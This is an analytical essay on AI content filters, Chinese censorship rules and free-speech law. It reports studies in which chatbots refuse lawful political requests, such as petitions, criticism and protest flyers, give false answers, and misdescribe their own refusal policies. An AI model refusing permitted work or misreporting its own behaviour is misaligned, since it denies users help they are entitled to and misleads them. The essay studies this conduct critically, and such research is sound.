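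In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which describes almost any popular chatbot. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the company must do both before releasing the service. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the rest of the Chinese internet.

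China's committee on cybersecurity standards published a guide to the assessment in February 2024, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Officials then turned it into a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. An appendix lists 31 safety risks. The list opens with the political content that Article 4 bans and goes on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. A company works through the standard roughly in this order:

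1. *Choosing data.* The company checks a random sample from each source before collecting any text, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", it may not use the source.
2. *Filtering.* It removes such information from all the remaining training data, using keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.
3. *Training.* Staff label examples of the 31 risks, and at least one reviewer approves each label. The company can then train the model on these examples and retest it after every update.
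4. *Testing.* At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
5. *Refusing.* The model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content. It must answer all others.

The standard classes all of this as safety. The Chinese word in its title, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", and an answer that undermines national unity fails the same test as one that promotes ethnic hatred. The standard is a strong example for critics who say that "dangerous" has no fixed meaning.

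The fifth step forbids a company to refuse a question just to be on the safe side, a rule that Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 would have broken. But a Chinese company that lets banned content through can lose its service, and the refusal rates in the studies below suggest that companies worry much more about that mistake than about refusing too often.

Officials may also expect more than the standard requires. Ball and Hackemann, citing a 2024 report by Lin, write that the CAC requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe. Companies also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The standard's minimum is 2,000 test questions, plus a library of 10,000 keywords, according to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions. The standard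 is formally a recommendation, but its stated purpose is to support registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval.

The duties continue after release. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, keep records of what they did and report them. Since some political organizing is illegal in China, a user who asks a chatbot for help with it could be reported as well as refused.

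China has enforced these rules more actively since 2025. From April to July that year, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report that the security company 360 and DeepInsight Technology had improved their models' accuracy at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". They count 238 services that completed registration in 2024. By November 2025 the total was 611, along with 306 apps, according to the research institute CEIAS. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, which sets many of the penalties, raised the fines from January 2026. The American translators of the new standard still doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

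### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They based the questions on events that censors had scrubbed from social media, on Human Rights Watch reports, and on Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

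Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A student who had never heard of Liu might believe this, whereas a refusal would at least show that something was missing. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

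The gap could have causes other than censorship. Chinese companies train on more Chinese text, which censors have already cleaned, and may have different customers in mind. Pan and Xu therefore repeated the comparison in English, where the gap between Chinese and American models remained much larger than the gap between languages. They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on which the two groups of models differed much less. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. These results fit the view that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is a single early model from a project with academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause.

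*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as a petition. Each request has three versions, 216 in all, that differ only in the names of the cities and the government. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

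| Explicit refusals, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the first row, because a model that was only being cautious would refuse to help with the same petition wherever it took place. The second row is surprising because the American models helped with almost every request about other places but refused nearly a quarter of those about China, though no Chinese regulator had approved these models.

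Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors leave much criticism alone and concentrate on posts that could bring people together. The Chinese models partly followed this pattern, refusing 54% of requests to organize people *in support of* the government and only 24% of requests to express support without organizing anyone. But they also refused 42% of requests that merely criticized a government. When asked to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four models correctly labeled 95% of the plain criticism as harmless by the censors' standard. The fourth sometimes refused this task too.

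So the models can distinguish criticism from organizing but often refuse both. This is the best evidence so far for the critics' premise that companies over-comply, since the models seem to block speech that state censors often tolerate. It isn't conclusive, because Liu and colleagues could observe only the models' answers, not the reasons for them. The companies may have feared the regulator, or training against other harms may have made the models more likely to refuse anything that sounds political.

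An inspector who counted only outright refusals would also have judged the Chinese-language service to be freer than it was. When asked in Chinese, the models often answered without helping, by hedging heavily or recommending official channels. These evasions made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

Overall refusal rates are even less informative because, like the total for Russia's register, they reveal little about which subjects are blocked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025, using material based on Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of it. DeepSeek refused less, 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but the subjects it refused most included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

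Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. They collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and replaced each with a bland question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. If a model still refused, they counted the refusal as censorship, because the new question contained no harmful request. Most of the seven models refused at least some of these questions. The test is good at finding a ban on a whole topic, but it can't reveal the motive, so it would probably also have counted Fable 5's refusal to discuss giraffes as censorship.

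### American models and foreign speech laws

Some models made outside China also treat criticism of some governments as off limits. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a study by the Oversight Board, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is paid for by a trust that Meta funded. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and collected 13,524 answers.

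*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) compared five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it asked the models to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions. All the requests were in English and came from an address in Australia. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. They refused 45% of requests about China.

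The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused: permissive places | Refused: restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, has the widest gap in the table. It wrote all five flyers the board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It wrote none against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping, and sometimes claimed that it never produced such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro told the board it could not generate content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", the laws against insulting a monarch. This doesn't prove that Google programmed Thai law into Gemini, because,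 as the board points out, models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Two Google models also behaved quite differently from each other, which makes a company-wide rule less likely.

Some of the gap might come from refusals meant to protect the user. The flyer prompt placed the protest in the country concerned, and someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Bangkok can go to prison. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive ones. The board argues that the refusals it found would also affect people planning a demonstration in Brisbane about events in China, but it never tested a prompt that placed the protest there.

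Concern for the user doesn't explain Taiwan's refusal rate. Taiwan protects political speech well, yet its rate was the fifth highest of the ten places, ahead of Turkey and another country that jails people for such criticism. The models, especially Anthropic's, may have learned to treat the whole subject of Taiwan as sensitive.

The chatbots could have learned this from their training text without anyone intending it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when the question is in Chinese. In an example given by the Associated Press, ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. Waight and colleagues trace such differences to state media in the training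 data. They found no evidence that any government had set out to influence the chatbots, though they expect governments to try.

The board tested the DeepSeek models through Google's cloud, with the cloud's content filters switched off, and DeepSeek-V3 still gave favourable answers to all 60 of the opinion questions about China that it answered. A separate classifier on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused this, so the bias must be in the model itself. Companies that download the model and build products on it will probably pass the bias on to their customers. A required filter that consists only of a classifier would not spread in this way, which is an advantage of the American and European approach.

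The board wants companies to publish the government requests they receive about their models' answers, and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected a reply. SpeechMap recommends similar disclosure. This would expose direct orders but would do little about patterns a model has learned from censored text, since the company may not know about them.

### Pressure over political answers in democracies

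No American law dictates what chatbots say about politics, but officials have tried to influence their political answers through government purchasing, consumer protection and public demands.

President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. A government may reasonably care about bias in the tools its own staff use, and the order doesn't apply to what companies sell to the public. But a company with one main model may find it easier to change that model for everyone than to keep a separate version for federal agencies. The order also leaves companies guessing how an official will judge a disputed answer, because it demands neutrality while singling out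 one side's ideas.

A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would affect ordinary users. In a draft policy statement published in July 2026, the FTC (2026) said that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its model's answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives". The draft followed a December 2025 executive order and is aimed partly at state law. The FTC argues that Colorado's AI act appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims.

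Some of this is ordinary consumer protection. A company that advertised an impartial assistant and secretly trained it to praise one party would be misleading its customers. But a federal agency would have to decide which answers are distorted. Calvert notes that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) warns against a "Federal Truth Commission". The EFF (2026), from a different part of the political spectrum, called the proposal a "viewpoint-based prior restraint" in its comment to the agency.

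Missouri attorney general Andrew Bailey's letter to OpenAI shows how such a theory can work in practice. Bailey threatened to investigate ChatGPT's low ranking of Trump on antisemitism, calling the answer "objectively" wrong and citing the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem. He was disputing a judgment about a president rather than correcting a fact. Bailey evidently understood that informal government pressure can restrict speech. As FIRE points out, he had also represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where he argued that federal officials had violated the First Amendment by pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19.

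Marsha Blackburn had a better reason to object to Google's Gemma model, which had defamed her. Google withdrew it from consumers, but people could still run it themselves because Gemma is an open model. Mchangama also cites an October 2025 warning from the Dutch data protection authority that chatbots from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral were "unreliable and clearly biased", because their voting advice before a national election leaned towards parties on the far left and far right. A public warning like that leaves voters free to use the chatbots and gives the companies something specific to dispute, so it is much less troubling than a private request would have been.

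Critics of required filters can rightly cite these cases as proof that officials in democracies want to influence chatbots' political answers. Safety advocates can reply, also rightly, that none of these officials needed a rule about weapons or hacking to apply pressure.

A filter requirement could still make such pressure harder to see. Bailey had to write a letter that anyone could read and mock, but an official who regularly meets a company about its safeguards could raise a political complaint in those meetings. The risk is greatest when the same government both reviews models for security and objects to their politics, as the Trump administration does with the strongest models. So far there is no public sign that it has combined the two. The closest check is SpeechMap's test of Fable 5 after its return, in which few answers had changed.

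## Whether courts would stop a misused filter requirement

An American official who used a safety review to change a chatbot's political answers would probably violate the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. Safety advocates rely on judges to enforce that limit, but critics doubt judges would get the chance, because someone would have to learn of the official's demand, prove it and sue before the matter was over.

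The First Amendment binds only the government, so users have no constitutional claim against a company that adopts a filter for its own reasons, however bad the filter is. When officials require a filter, a court must first decide whether an AI model's answers are speech, because that affects how closely it will examine the requirement.

### Who is speaking when a chatbot answers

The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI outputs are protected speech. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that they are no one's protected speech. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer's engineers did not write the model's parameters, can't predict most of its answers, and built it to produce almost any statement, including opinions they would reject. Salib compares them to parents, who do not speak through their child. Users ask questions to get words they haven't thought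 of. A company has speech rights only through the people behind it, so it can't claim speech that belongs to none of them.

Salib, who also advises the Center for AI Safety, still gives AI output some protection, because Americans have an interest in hearing speakers who lack rights themselves, such as foreigners abroad, and because they use chatbots as tools to write their own speech. Courts are more lenient towards laws that burden listening or tools. Salib thinks this would leave lawmakers a lot of room for safety rules, but not unlimited room.

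In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues from the reader's rights instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, not those of the publisher in Beijing. Barthold concludes that Americans may receive information from any source, including a language model.

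Salib and Barthold both accept that listeners have rights, but they disagree about how strong those rights are. *Lamont* supports Barthold, because the Court struck down a law whose burden was as small as returning a postcard. But that law singled out political ideas, and a judge might give less protection to someone who wants a protocol for growing a pathogen.

Barthold's second argument is that a developer's choices about training data and guardrails are similar to a platform's choices about which posts to show, which the Supreme Court treated as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Several civil-liberties groups applied this reasoning to Anthropic in FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). They argued that Claude's safeguards express the company's values, so the government cannot make Anthropic remove them, just as it cannot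 make a newspaper print an article.

If courts accept this theory, a developer could resist an order to tighten a filter as well as an order to loosen one. The theory would not help a user whose developer willingly does what officials want. Barthold's argument about readers therefore matters more to users whose requests are refused.

Rulings so far are few and preliminary. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", but allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In March 2026 a California judge applied First Amendment scrutiny to claims by xAI, but that case concerned a law on disclosing training data,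 not what a model may answer.

### How strict the test would be

If AI output gets at least some protection, the outcome depends largely on which test the court applies:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law aims at something other than the message but burdens speech along the way | A substantial interest, and a burden no greater than it needs |
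| Strict scrutiny | The law applies because of what the speech says | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Prior restraint rules | An order or licence stops speech in advance | For an order, near-certain grave harm; for a licence, prompt review by a judge |

A duty to block help with biological weapons looks content-based, because a classifier has to analyze the content of each answer to determine whether the duty applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government could easily show that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but it would be harder to show that the filter serves that interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

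In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a 2011 case on violent video games, the Supreme Court said that the government bears the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof isn't enough. A lawyer challenging a biology filter would cite the laboratory trial in which beginners with AI did no better at the core tasks than those without it, and would ask why the government couldn't rely on vetted access instead. A law that forced a company to block high-school biology would almost certainly fail in court.

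Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues for the more lenient test. It was published in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers to show that their models lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities, or to take precautions against their use. The article argues that such a law regulates what a model can do, regardless of what the model expresses. It compares the law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

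The comparison with fire works better for filters on exploits than for filters on explanations of biology. A fire spreads regardless of what the person who set it meant to express, and an exploit runs on a computer whether or not anyone reads it. But an explanation of how a virus evades the immune system is dangerous only if someone understands it and acts on it, which is also how most speech has its effects.

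The closest Supreme Court precedent is probably *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Some Americans wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil groups to use international law and petition the United Nations. The State Department had listed both groups as terrorist organizations, and a federal statute banned giving them training or expert advice. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct, but the Court disagreed and applied a more demanding test because the statute restricted speech that passed on a specific skill. FIRE et al. cite the case to show that national security doesn't lower the standard.

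In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a ban on training listed terrorist groups. The justices deferred to officials' judgement that even peaceful training could help terrorists. That precedent could help defend a filter on far more dangerous skills. But a filter applies to everyone who asks, while the ban covered only training for listed groups, and the Court stressed that people could still say what they liked independently of those groups.

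### Instructions for crimes, and computer code

The First Amendment doesn't protect all speech that helps criminals. The best-known exception, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), covers speech that aims to incite imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. It rarely fits technical instructions, which usually don't urge anyone to do anything. The exception for speech that is part of a crime, such as telling an accomplice how to open a safe, fits them better.

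In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals. Since 1999, it has been a federal crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the instruction to be used for a violent crime or knows that the learner intends to use it for one.

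According to Lawfare, the capabilities SB 1047 covered would almost certainly fall within an exception for dangerous or low-value speech. This seems too confident, because the exceptions for aiding crime usually depend on what the speaker knows or intends, and a company serving millions of people doesn't know which of them is planning an attack. The exceptions could justify blocking the most clearly malicious requests, such as one from a user who announces a plan to poison a reservoir. But they don't cover a virologist's unexplained question or most of the other requests in a classifier's safety margin, so the government would need a separate justification for blocking those.

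Hacking filters also raise the question of whether exploits, which are computer code, are protected speech. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption export rules. It held by two votes to one that source code can be protected speech. It also found the licensing rules to be an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials nearly unlimited discretion and provided no prompt review in court. *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government relaxed the rules before any final decision.

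*Junger v. Daley* (2000) did produce a lasting ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, so the court said restrictions on it only had to pass intermediate scrutiny. A year later, another appeals court used the same test to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

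These cases support a narrow rule against writing working exploits much better than a rule against explaining biology in prose. That is awkward for safety advocates such as Amodei, who expects biological risks to be the harder of the two to manage.

### Stopping speech in advance

American judges are especially hostile to prior restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The six justices in the majority gave different reasons, but lawyers often treat Justice Potter Stewart's as the standard. He wrote that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought that an article on the hydrogen bomb met this standard. Evidence about AI uplift consists of probabilities with wide margins of error,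 so it would seldom show that such damage would "surely" result.

Licensing systems face a procedural test, which comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at a Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and said that a censorship system needs three safeguards:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove the opposite.
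2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, with a fixed limit.
3. The court must decide promptly.

A statute that fines developers for lacking a filter would probably not count as a prior restraint, because lawyers usually reserve that term for orders and licences, even though a filter stops the user's answer before it exists. A power to block a model's release is much closer to film licensing, so Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves the decision to a judge, fits *Freedman* better than the FRONTIER Act does. The government could reply that the Court doesn't require all three safeguards for permits issued without regard to the content of speech, such as permits to use a park. It could add that the government would be judging what a model can do, not the opinions it expresses.

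The order against Fable 5 had none of these safeguards. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, didn't go to court, and his letter set no date for the restriction to end.

### Whether using Fable was an export

A court might reject an order like Lutnick's without ruling on speech, if Congress never gave the Commerce Department the power he used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions his letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The other is a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

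Both depend on there being an export. Under the export rules, a company exports technology if it "releases" the technology to a foreigner, even one living in the United States. When someone uses Fable, the prompt goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's parameters stay on the servers. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It had also classed cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover.

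The government could answer that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters this by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rule on releases to foreigners in the United States excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers shouldn't count as an export just because they can be used for distillation.

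Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include software for cyberattacks, so an answer that contained such information could be an export. This theory would fit exploit code fairly well, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models, not particular answers. A control on the parameters would have a stronger legal basis but would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

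Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued the US government in Washington on June 23, 2026 over the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said that Fable was integral to its platform and that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

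Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. By early December there was no reported ruling in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, and the government can argue that the withdrawal left the court nothing to decide. Legion could respond that officials may impose such controls again, since Lutnick never said he lacked the power. The Export Control Reform Act is another obstacle because it exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law for challenging government agencies. Legion would have to show that Lutnick went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution.

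### Proving that an official caused the refusal

Officials can also apply pressure without issuing an order. In an early example, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and relied on police to follow up. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court treated the scheme as an unlawful system of informal censorship.

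*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun-rights groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade companies, but may not threaten a company to suppress someone else's speech. Judges consider the official's tone and powers, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. But in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

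*Vullo* would apply directly to an official who offered an AI company a smoother safety review in return for blocking criticism of a war. But a court could act only if someone sued. The company could easily do so because it would know what the official had said, but it might prefer to keep the official's goodwill. Its users would have more reason to sue but much less evidence of the offer.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be for such users to get a court to intervene. Two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Supreme Court rejected their request for an injunction 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure. Each user therefore had to link a particular restriction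 to a particular official's demand and show that this was likely to happen again, and none did.

A person whose chatbot refuses a question would also have trouble proving that the government caused the refusal, because Anthropic and its rivals built classifiers before any official required them. The strongest plaintiff might be a programmer whom Fable's new classifier blocked in July, since Lutnick had said publicly that his department helped approve the model. Even that programmer would have to prove that officials had insisted on the stricter setting, which Anthropic had relaxed by September.

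### Two courts on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that judges can disagree about an official's motive even when the official has published it. After Anthropic rejected the department's contract terms in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, then formally named it a supply chain risk under two statutes. According to Lawfare, one of these statutes allows a direct challenge in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in California.

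On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the four-page memo justifying his decision cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's conduct also contradicted its stated fear of sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation became final, a senior official emailed that a new contract was "very close".

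The government argued that a disagreement over contract terms was not speech. Judge Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo*, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check" for punishing critics. The judge granted a permanent injunction and refused to delay it, though the Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld it by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the ban. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding,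 and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorize the ban, and she did not address the speech question.

The judges read the same timeline differently partly because they assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive and then made the government prove it would have done the same anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the ban.

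On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

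Neither court's reasoning depended on whether Claude's answers are speech, because Anthropic had made public statements of its own. A company that quietly refused to add a filter would have a weaker case. If Katsas's reasoning prevailed, officials could say they had punished the refusal, not an opinion. The company would then have to argue that leaving a model unfiltered is itself expression, and so rely on the unsettled theory in the civil-liberties groups' brief.

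### The European test

European law is less hostile to restrictions but asks more about how officials impose them. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A restriction is lawful if it passes three tests:

- *Legality.* It must have a basis in law that people can find and understand, with safeguards against arbitrary use.
- *Legitimate aim.* It must serve a purpose that the Convention lists, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime.
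- *Proportionality.* It must meet a pressing need and restrict no more than that need justifies.

A filter on help with weapons would easily pass the second test, but a secret filter could fail the first, much as Russia's website blocks did. Whether a filter passes the third can change over time. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could stop newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, but could not keep the ban in place after the book went on sale in the United States. By the same logic, a required filter should lapse once the information is freely available elsewhere.

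The European Union's top court has ruled on a law that in effect required filters. Poland challenged a 2019 copyright directive that made large platforms check what users upload. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only because it contained safeguards for lawful material. The court said that a filter that can't adequately tell lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. A law requiring Fable's first biology filter would probably have failed that test. But the AI Act doesn't require any particular filter, so a European user would still struggle to show that a refusal came from the Act and not from the company.

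### Three filter rules before a judge

Suppose Congress passed a narrow statute requiring developers to keep detailed instructions for making listed pathogens, and working exploits for unpatched flaws in critical systems, from users they had not vetted. The government would need test results to add an item to the list, a judge would review disputes quickly, and each item would expire unless officials renewed it. This law would very likely survive intermediate scrutiny and have a reasonable chance under strict scrutiny. Its weakest part would be the safety margin, because a virologist who couldn't get vetted might persuade a court that the law was unconstitutional as applied to ordinary research. The court could then exempt such research and leave the rest of the law in force.

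A secret agreement would be much harder to challenge, even if its contents were worse. Officials and a company might settle on a classifier's threshold in a series of meetings, with no statute and no published terms. If officials had threatened the company in order to suppress speech, the arrangement would violate the First Amendment under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*. If the company had agreed willingly, the arrangement might not even count as government action. The company would have little reason to sue, and a user without documents would probably fail, as the plaintiffs in *Murthy* did. A European court would ask for the legal basis and find none, but the user would first have to prove that the agreement existed. Requiring officials to disclose their demands would help more than any change in free-speech doctrine.

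The third rule would also make developers block answers that could manipulate people's political beliefs. American courts would almost certainly strike down this requirement. The Supreme Court has protected even a man's lies about winning the Medal of Honor, and Lawfare, which defends safety laws, accepts that courts would strike down a ban on AI criticism of the government. Judges could remove the persuasion requirement and leave the limits on weapons in place. European judges would be more willing to accept a rule against covert manipulation during an election, but they would want the law to define manipulation clearly enough for developers to distinguish it from a campaign speech.
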